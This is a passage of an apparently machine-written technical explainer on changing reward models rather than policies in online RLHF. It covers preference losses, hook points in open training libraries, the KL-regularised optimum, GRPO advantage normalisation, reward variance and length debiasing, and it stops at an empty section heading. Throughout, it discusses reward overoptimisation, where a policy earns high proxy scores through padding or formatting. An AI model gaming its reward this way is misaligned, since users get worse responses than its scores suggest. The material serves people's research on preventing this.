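# Intervening on the reward model instead of the policy in online RLHF

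## How online RLHF uses a reward model and where it can be changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People, or an AI system standing in for them, compare pairs of responses. Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In online RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the scores for each batch determine the next update to its weights.

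The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce responses that score well for the wrong reasons, such as padding or heavy formatting. Developers can restrain the policy, or they can change the reward model or its score at several points between the preference data and the policy update. Making the reward model more accurate on a test set doesn't necessarily change how the trained policy behaves, and some studies test only the reward model.

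### The preference loss and the reward head

Most reward models start as pretrained language models. A language model ends in an unembedding layer, which turns the last hidden state (the vector of activations computed for the final token) into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a reward head that outputs one number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this with the open Pythia models: they removed the unembedding layers from models of 14 million, 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, added a scalar head, and had reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. A linear head computes

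r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the last hidden state, w a learned vector of the same length as h, and b a constant. All that the network has computed about a response reaches the score through this one dot product. If a feature of the response, say a bulleted list, shifts h by some vector δ, the score moves by w · δ.

Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

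P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label the annotator chose:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

With equal scores, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen response raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so b cancels, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 4 from one reward model need not match a 4 from another. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that scalar reward models trained this way provide no measure of uncertainty, and that the loss reduces a 51% preference and a 99%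 preference to the same hard label.

### One prompt through the loop

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy samples four responses, and the reward model scores them 3, 1, 1 and −1. The trainer converts each score into an advantage by subtracting a baseline. If the baseline is the group's mean of 1, the advantages are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The update then makes the tokens of the first response more probable and those of the last less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing. The updated policy samples responses to the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

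The reward model's weights normally stay fixed during policy training. The policy update uses the score as a plain number, so no gradient flows back through the reward model into the policy. Any code that changes this number before the trainer computes advantages changes the reward, whether it runs inside the reward model or in a few lines of Python after it.

Two algorithms account for most of the experiments discussed below. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses its predictions as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. As Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation sets out, it samples a group of G responses to each prompt and computes

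A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

which turns the example's advantages into roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Both algorithms limit the size of each step by clipping. They compare a token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it, and once that ratio has moved past 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the direction the advantage favours, the update gains nothing by pushing it further. The default ε for PPO in OpenRLHF, an open training library, is 0.2, according to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*.

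Many runs also include a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from a reference, usually the model it started as. The policy then maximises the expected score minus β times this divergence. In PPO the penalty commonly goes into the reward itself, which Coste and colleagues write as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_init(y | x)]

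where π is the current policy and π_init the starting one. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. OpenRLHF supports both arrangements and starts β at 0.01. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, sets β to 0 for GRPO by default, on the strength of several recent studies that found the term inessential. That default has an easily missed side effect: the trainer logs the KL divergence only when β is non-zero, so a developer who keeps the default loses the quantity against which most research plots overoptimisation.

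Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without any training. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output. This selection produces a KL divergence from the original policy of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural) for N = 1,000. Researchers often use best-of-N as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning. It tests the reward model under selection pressure, but the policy's weights never change, so a good best-of-N result is not yet evidence about a trained policy.

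### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward design

To measure how far a reward model's score can mislead a policy, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's responses throughout training, and that many human labels would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality, and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, to stand in for the imperfect proxies that developers have in practice. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-N and PPO, and tracked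 the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy's score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. That divergence is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, α sets how much true quality rises per unit of distance, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula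 cannot hold close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they later extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller β, so their gold score held up under more optimisation, while in reinforcement learning a single α fit all proxy sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to responses drifting away from the kind on which the proxy trained. If answer length tracks quality throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, not something they measured directly. Many attempts to repair reward models rely on the same reasoning, because it attributes the damage to particular features that stop tracking quality. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when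 trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one and overoptimised by about the same amount.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again through over-optimisation, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation across the two methods. The two looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-N curves are therefore at best a rough guide to how PPO will behave at a given KL.

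Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold and proxy models come from similar networks and may share errors, in which case the gold score would not reflect a failure that a person would notice. The design also leaves out any mismatch between what annotators choose and what they want.

The same pattern appears in other settings. Coste and colleagues reproduced it qualitatively with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also added a condition in which they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. When quality was measured by GPT-4's judgments, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods,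 with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. The experiments used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million about doubles it and raises the attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4. The experiments optimised against the proxies with best-of-N and by tilting the base policy's distribution towards high proxy scores, not with PPO or GRPO. If the law carries over to those algorithms, collecting more of the same preference data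 reduces overoptimisation only slowly, and changing what the reward model responds to looks more attractive.

### Changing the reward and changing the policy

A KL penalty, the standard restraint on the policy, applies to every departure from the starting model, whether towards better answers or longer ones. When Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient in PPO, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. In the noisy-label experiments of Coste and colleagues, a KL penalty alone eliminated overoptimisation only at a coefficient of 0.2, with a significant loss of performance. When they also changed the reward, by combining five reward models conservatively, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and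 they saw no notable loss. Both teams trained policies, so these results are evidence about behaviour as well as reward-model accuracy, though in both cases another reward model judged the outputs.

Developers can also act on the policy in other ways. They can change its loss, for instance by tightening the clipping range. They can change its data by choosing different prompts or discarding some sampled responses before the update. They can also use activation steering, which adds a vector to the policy's hidden states while it generates text. Steering changes the output immediately, but developers have to keep applying it for as long as the model is in use.

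An intervention on the reward model leaves nothing to maintain after training, because the reward model is not deployed with the policy. However, it changes the policy only indirectly, and its effect has to persist through sampling, advantage computation and thousands of updates before it shows in what the policy writes. For example, removing a preference for bulleted lists from the reward model removes the pressure towards them, but it does not remove a tendency the policy already had to write them, or change the reward for a correlated feature, such as length, that the reward model still favours.

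### The hook points and the access they need

Here, a hook is a point in the training loop or inside the reward model where code can read or change the reward computation. The table lists the hooks in the order someone building a run would meet them.

| Hook point | What the builder changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The preference data or the loss that fits the reward model | Preference data, training code and the compute to fit the model |
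| Activations | Hidden states inside the reward model while it scores | The loaded network and its layers; the weights can stay fixed |
| Reward head | The vector w or the constant b | The head's weights, plus hidden states for anyone who refits it |
| Aggregation | The rule that turns several scores into one | A score from every reward model for the same response |
| Score transformation | The number itself, by rescaling, clipping or bending it | The score, and sometimes statistics over a batch |
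| Added penalty | A term that lowers the score when some signal is present | The text for length or format; hidden states for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from them |
| Retraining | The reward model's weights while the policy trains | Fresh policy responses, new labels and a way to load new weights mid-run |

A score transformation requires the least access to the reward model. It works even when the model is hosted by someone else and returns only a score. It is also the most limited intervention, because a function of the score alone cannot distinguish two responses with the same score, even if one got it by being correct and the other by being long. Distinguishing them requires information from the text, a second reward model, or the hidden state from which the head computed the score.

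### What the open training libraries expose

TRL's GRPO trainer takes its rewards through an argument called `reward_funcs`. According to Hugging Face, a developer can supply the name of a saved model, a sequence-classification model already loaded in memory (the usual format for a scalar reward model), or a Python function. The trainer calls the function with the prompts, the completions, the completions' token IDs, the training state and any extra dataset columns. The function returns one number per completion, or `None` for a sample to which it does not apply. When a developer supplies several rewards, the trainer adds them, with weights if the configuration gives any. A developer can therefore add a penalty as a second function in the list. The trainer logs the mean and spread of each reward separately, so the developer can see whether a rising total comes from the reward model or from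 the penalty. Because the function receives the training state, a penalty can grow during the run.

OpenRLHF accepts a trained reward model, the address of a remote server that returns scores over HTTP, or a Python file containing `reward_func(queries, prompts, labels)`. It can also normalise rewards by a running mean and standard deviation, penalise overlong responses, and clamp raw rewards to a range that defaults to −10 to 10. With the default range, a custom function that returns −50 to forbid a behaviour has the same effect as one that returns −10.

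In verl, a third open library, the custom function is `compute_score(data_source, solution_str, ground_truth, extra_info)`. *Reward Loop*, Ding's guide to reward computation in the library, also describes a larger unit called the reward manager. Developers can replace it with their own class to control how the library prepares and scores each sample. A scalar reward model runs as an independent server behind a router. The training code sends the prompt and response in a "classify" request and reads one number from the reply. By default, the server shares hardware with the policy and starts scoring once the whole batch of responses is complete. On separate hardware, it can score each response as soon as it is finished.

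When the reward model runs on a separate server, an operator can load a retrained version at the same address without changing the training code, and can query several reward models through one router. But the hidden states stay on the server, so a developer who wants to edit activations has to do it there, before the server returns the score.

The usual tool for that is a forward hook, a function attached to one layer of a network that runs every time the layer produces an output. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) attached hooks to the transformer blocks of reward models, the repeated layers that make up the network. Each hook removed components associated with Markdown formatting from the block's hidden states and passed the result to the next block, without changing the model's weights. They evaluated the edit on RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, so their result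 is about the reward model and not a policy. A developer could use the same kind of hook in an online run wherever they hold the reward model as an object in memory. In TRL, they could attach it to the loaded model before handing the model to the trainer, or load the model inside a custom reward function. With OpenRLHF or verl, the natural place is a scoring server that the developer writes or modifies.

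A reward function that works only with the text it receives cannot identify which features of the response moved the reward model's score, edit the head, or apply a probe to the last hidden state, unless it runs a reward model of its own. In verl, for example, the default reward manager decodes the policy's token IDs into text and passes `compute_score` a string. The function can count words, match patterns, check an answer, or query another model for a judgment.

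The policy's internal states are harder to access, because the custom functions in all three libraries receive the policy's responses but not the activations that produced them. To base a penalty on those activations, a developer has to either change the trainer or run a second copy of the policy on the finished response. The copy goes out of date each time the policy is updated unless the developer also updates the copy's weights.

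## How a change in the reward alters the policy

An edit at any of the hooks reaches the policy as a change in the reward for a sampled response. Some edits change the reward but not the trained policy. Others change the policy under one trainer's settings but have no effect under another's. A formula for the policy that training aims at explains much of this. The rest depends on how the updates approach that policy, since most runs stop well short of it.

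### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

For one prompt x, the objective with a KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the sums run over all possible responses and π_ref is the reference policy. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output as it generates, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

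r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β + λ = 0

Only the first two terms vary from one response to another. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total rescaled to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, and proves that maximising J is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the policy to π*.

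For any two responses, Z(x) drops out:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β)

Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses that differ only in verbosity, and the reward model scores the verbose one 1.0 higher. At β = 0.5, the odds of the verbose response are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the optimal policy writes it 88% of the time. If an intervention cuts the gap to 0.2, the odds fall to e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, and the policy writes the verbose response 60% of the time. If the developer then lowers β to 0.1, perhaps because the repaired reward model looks safe to optimise harder, the verbose response returns to 88%. The policy's preference depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, which is 2 in both the first and last cases, so knowing that an intervention removed 80% of a bias from the scores isn't enough to predict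 how much of the bias the policy will show.

The formula describes the optimal policy, but a run of a few epochs may end far from it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that PPO and GRPO optimise surrogate objectives that only approximate J. When β is zero, TRL's default for GRPO, the formula does not apply, and in principle the policy moves all its probability to the highest-scoring responses.

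### Offsets and changes of scale

Adding a constant c to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies each term exp(r/β) by exp(c/β). Z(x) scales by the same factor, so π* stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the same optimum with the advantage in place of the reward, which removes Z(x) from the formula.

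Offsets also cancel in the expected gradient of each update. The policy gradient weights the gradient of log π(y | x) by the reward, so adding a quantity b(x) that doesn't depend on the response adds b(x) Σ_y ∇π(y | x) to the expected gradient. This term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this fact to justify subtracting a baseline, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

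A penalty that the prompt itself triggers doesn't affect the policy, because every response to that prompt loses the same amount. For example, if a filter deducts 5 points whenever a conversation mentions medicine, every response to a medical question loses 5 points. Changing the reward head's constant b has no effect for the same reason. These shifts no longer cancel out if a later step treats large and small scores differently. Adding 10 to the earlier example's scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 gives 13, 11, 11 and 9. OpenRLHF's default clamp would turn these into 10, 10, 10 and 9, so the best response would no longer score higher than the next two.

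Multiplying every reward by a positive number a does change π*, with the same effect as dividing β by a. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes this change from the advantages. If R becomes aR + b, the group's mean becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation aσ, so

[(aR + b) − (aμ + b)] / (aσ) = (R − μ) / σ

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards leaves only the sign of the reward gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise finds that for groups of two, the reward part of the objective depends only on which response scored higher.

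### How a partly removed bias returns

In a group of four responses of equal quality, two concise and two verbose, the rewards are (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (−1, −1, +1, +1). An intervention that removes 80% of the verbosity bias changes the rewards to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2). The mean and standard deviation are then both 0.1, so the advantages are still (−1, −1, +1, +1), and the policy receives the same push towards verbosity as before the intervention.

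The result is different when the responses also vary in something else. Suppose correctness is worth 1 point and the group contains one response of each kind: correct and concise, correct and verbose, wrong and concise, wrong and verbose. With a verbosity bonus of 1, the rewards are (1, 2, 0, 1), and being verbose raises a response's advantage by 1.41. With a bonus of 0.2, the rewards are (1, 1.2, 0, 0.2), and being verbose raises it by 0.39. Most of the reduction in the bonus carries over to the advantage, because correctness now supplies most of the spread in rewards. A partial repair can therefore work early in training and fail later, once the policy answers most prompts correctly and its responses to each prompt differ mainly in style. Scores from a real reward model vary for many reasons, so the first example, in which the effect returns completely, is the extreme case.

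In one set of experiments with agents, this effect made training collapse. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used GRPO to train language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 points and failure none, with a small extra reward for improved predictions of what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward supplied most of the remaining variation, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. Wang varied the extra reward's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and every run collapsed, with final success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of runs without the prediction reward. The coefficient cancels by the same arithmetic as in the verbosity example, although here a rule computed the reward, not a learned model, and the work is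 a single-author preprint.

A KL penalty in the loss doesn't restore the difference between a gap of 1.0 and one of 0.2. The division multiplies the smaller gap by 10 and the larger by 2, so both become 2. The KL term is also the same in both runs, so both policies receive identical updates and the 60% from the closed-form calculation no longer applies. *CorrGRPO* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling the advantages while β stays fixed changes the balance between reward and KL. If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, the division scales the score and the penalty together. The advantages then still change sign at the closed-form optimum, which depends on the size of the original gap.

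A developer can also stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three algorithms by how they treat this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide, so a reward gap of 0.2 produces a fifth of the push that a gap of 1.0 does. The drawback is that groups with small but meaningful differences have less influence. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, describes the division as a weight of 1/σ on each group. This weight evens out gradient sizes when there is a single objective, but it can distort training when the sizes of several rewards encode their priorities.

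Normalising over many prompts, as OpenRLHF does with a running mean and standard deviation, cancels a change in reward scale only if the change applies to every prompt. If verbosity accounts for a small part of the total spread, cutting its bonus from 1.0 to 0.2 keeps almost its full effect. *MO-GRPO* (2025) instead normalises each component of a summed reward separately before adding them. This prevents a component with an unusually large scale from dominating the sum, but it also means that cutting a separate verbosity reward to a fifth before normalisation has no effect, even in groups where correctness varies. Under ordinary GRPO, rescaling one component can change which of two responses has the higher total, as a developer would intend when they want correctness to outweigh style.

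### Reward variance and the speed of learning

An intervention can also change how fast the policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the current policy's responses to one prompt, which equals half the expected squared gap between two independently sampled responses:

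Var[r] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²], with y and y′ sampled from π(· | x)

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks responses, while the variance of its rewards depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives a policy's likely responses 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order, has perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Low reward variance slows learning even when the reward model ranks responses correctly. In a simplified policy with one adjustable logit per response (the number that the softmax converts into a probability), the expected gradient for a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. When the likely responses all score about the same, their advantages are close to zero. An unlikely response may have a large advantage, but its small probability keeps the product small, so the whole gradient is close to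 zero.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for any policy that generates text token by token. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which rules out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. Because the result is a lower bound on time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

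Two further theorems use the simplified policy with a separate logit for each response. The first shows that, for any starting policy, the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly under a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly under one that is nearly always wrong. The accurate model ranks every response correctly, but with tiny differences in reward. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good response and misorders almost everything else, so probability shifts to that response in a time inversely proportional to its starting probability. The last theorem takes two good responses and two reward models, each of which rewards only one of them. A policy that often writes the first response and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second response and almost never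 the first. All three results assume exact gradients and very small steps.

Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which is why Razin and colleagues can prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. An intervention that corrects the ranking but compresses the gaps between scores could therefore look excellent under best-of-N and still train a policy slowly.

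The main experiment tested the theory by training policies from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five reward models, trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. A sixth was ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserved its perfect accuracy but lowered its variance. The policies were trained with RLOO, an algorithm that uses the other samples for the same prompt as a baseline and doesn't divide by their standard deviation.

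The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models raised it more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, however, the true reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

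These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and true-reward gain was 0.41. It fell to 0.26 when that policy's initial fine-tuning used the reward models' training data, which left the reward models with similar variances. The slow training with the sixth reward model also may not carry over to GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation would largely undo a factor of 0.001 applied to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt.

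The policy learned slowly from ArmoRM because of how the team put the reward models on a common scale. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts and responses, so that the total variance was 1. ArmoRM's average variance within a prompt was only 0.26. The rest of its variance, about three quarters, was between prompts, where it acts as an offset and cancels. The most effective learned model on this measure had a within-prompt variance of 0.63.

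A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The table gives the gain in true reward for the policies with about 1 billion parameters. "Fine-tuned" means that the team first trained the base model on preferred UltraFeedback responses.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
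| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model depended on the policy, although the top two for Pythia were too close to separate. RM-Tulu-V2-8B did best for the fine-tuned Llama model despite scoring 74.5 on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, compared with 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. Training the fine-tuned Llama model with RM-Gemma-2B raised that reward model's score by 0.90 but the true reward by only 0.27. The high variance made the policy learn quickly, but much of what it learned was the reward model's errors. When the team repeated the runs with GRPO, the same reward models came first for Pythia and Llama-Instruct, but all four were indistinguishable for the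 fine-tuned Llama model.

If the policy's responses to a prompt differ mainly in verbosity, removing the verbosity bias from the reward model also removes most of the reward variance. The policy then changes more slowly, so after a fixed number of steps it may look less biased only because it has changed less. Comparing runs with the original and repaired reward models at equal KL, as well as at equal steps, helps to separate the effect of the repair from the effect of slower training. Multiplying the rewards to restore the variance isn't an easy fix, because it amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it didn't alter the trends. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more deliberate way of adjusting the rewards to increase their variance.

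### Errors on likely and unlikely responses

The product of probability and advantage also determines which scoring errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses a simplified policy on a single prompt and sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never writes has a negligible effect, even with exact gradients that take every response into account. But the guarantee behind this result weakens exponentially with training time, so it gives little assurance for a long run in which the policy drifts towards such responses. An error that leaves a poor response below the policy's average score is usually harmless too, because the response still has a negative advantage.

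Reward errors on common, middling responses matter more. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, the policy shifted toward it first and training stalled there. Lowering its reward to −1 made the reward less accurate, but the policy then moved directly to the best response. A partial repair can fail for the same reason. A verbose, poor response whose score has dropped from the top to the middle can still gain probability if the policy writes it often and its score stays above the average.

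Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a misranking when every inferior response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in true reward, again measured with ArmoRM. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

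### Limits common to all reward changes

Changing the reward cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples. In the closed-form optimum, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its score, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires the reference to cover every response that the optimised policy may produce. A language model rarely gives a response exactly zero probability, but a rare enough response may never be sampled during training. If a behaviour appears once in a million responses, the trainer needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it once, and its score cannot affect any update until then.

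If a desired behaviour does not appear in the policy's samples, developers can fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of it, choose prompts that elicit it, or steer the policy's activations while it generates training responses. Once the behaviour appears, the reward model can reinforce it. With steering, the trainer also has to account for the responses coming from a different distribution than that of the policy it is updating.

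A reward also cannot separate responses that it scores equally. Equal scores multiply the responses' probabilities by the same factor, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio they had under the reference policy. If one response reached a correct answer by sound reasoning and another by a lucky guess, and both score 1, the reward favours neither. In GRPO, when all responses in a group get the same score, each has an advantage of zero. Filtering the policy's samples or adding a term to its loss helps only if the developer has information that distinguishes the responses, such as a check of the reasoning steps, and the developer could just as well add that information to the reward.

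A reward computed from the text cannot specify why the policy behaves as it does. Suppose two policies write the same short answers throughout training, one because it tracks how much detail the user wants and the other because it stops after about 150 words. They earn the same reward and have the same KL divergence from the reference, so the objective scores them equally. They differ only when someone asks for a long essay. Adding such requests to the training prompts would give these two policies different rewards, but other policies may still write the same answers to every training prompt. A penalty based on the policy's hidden states uses more than the text, but it constrains only the property that its probe measures.

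Steering the policy or training its internal representations can directly change the computation behind a behaviour, which a text-based reward cannot do. Both methods require the developer to know which representation encodes the unwanted reason for the behaviour. Even then, correct behaviour on the training prompts is weak evidence that the reason has changed, because the policy that stopped at 150 words also behaved correctly on those prompts.

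## Training a reward model to ignore irrelevant features

The preference loss teaches a reward model to use whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones, relevant or not. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, give the example of a dataset in which the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, so a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. More data of the same kind may not help. If length and quality were perfectly correlated, a model that scored length could predict every label as well as one that scored quality, and the loss could not distinguish them.

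To fix a reward model during training, developers have to supply something the labels lack. They can measure the unwanted feature, add training pairs in which that feature doesn't predict the label, constrain what the network represents, or estimate which labels are unreliable.

### Separate heads for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, took the first of these routes for length. They placed two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L), and fitted their sum to the preferences:

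L_rank = −log σ([r_Q(x, y_chosen) + r_L(x, y_chosen)] − [r_Q(x, y_rejected) + r_L(x, y_rejected)])

A second term uses the Pearson correlation ρ between each head's scores and the number of tokens, computed over a minibatch:

L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Minimising the second term of the loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A third term, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weight vectors, pushes them towards orthogonality. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy these extra terms trivially, so the team normalised the weights. They discarded the length head before reinforcement learning and trained the policy only on the quality head's reward, r_Q.

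The reward model was built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and trained on 22,065 comparisons. Its rewards had almost no correlation with response length (−0.03). It was 69.2% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model. On pairs where people preferred the shorter response, its accuracy was 45.4%, which is better than the standard model's 39.3% but still worse than guessing. On pairs where people preferred the longer response, its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 86.8% for the standard model.

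Some of the remaining imbalance may be legitimate, since longer answers often contain more of what people want. But the correlation term can also miss a preference for length, because each minibatch mixes prompts. A head could favour longer responses to every prompt and still show no overall correlation if prompts with long answers received lower scores on average. The policy update cancels differences between prompts, which would leave only the preference for length.

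Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that uses the reward of the policy's most likely response as its baseline. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the starting model. Because GPT-4 favours long answers, the team plotted the results against average length and looked for the best result at each length. Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with the standard reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up (the starting model averaged 220), even though the standard runs also had reward clipping, length penalties and more tuning. Eight college students who compared responses of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies. The study is small, but it tests the trained policy without using another reward model as the judge.

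### Adding pairs that the feature cannot explain

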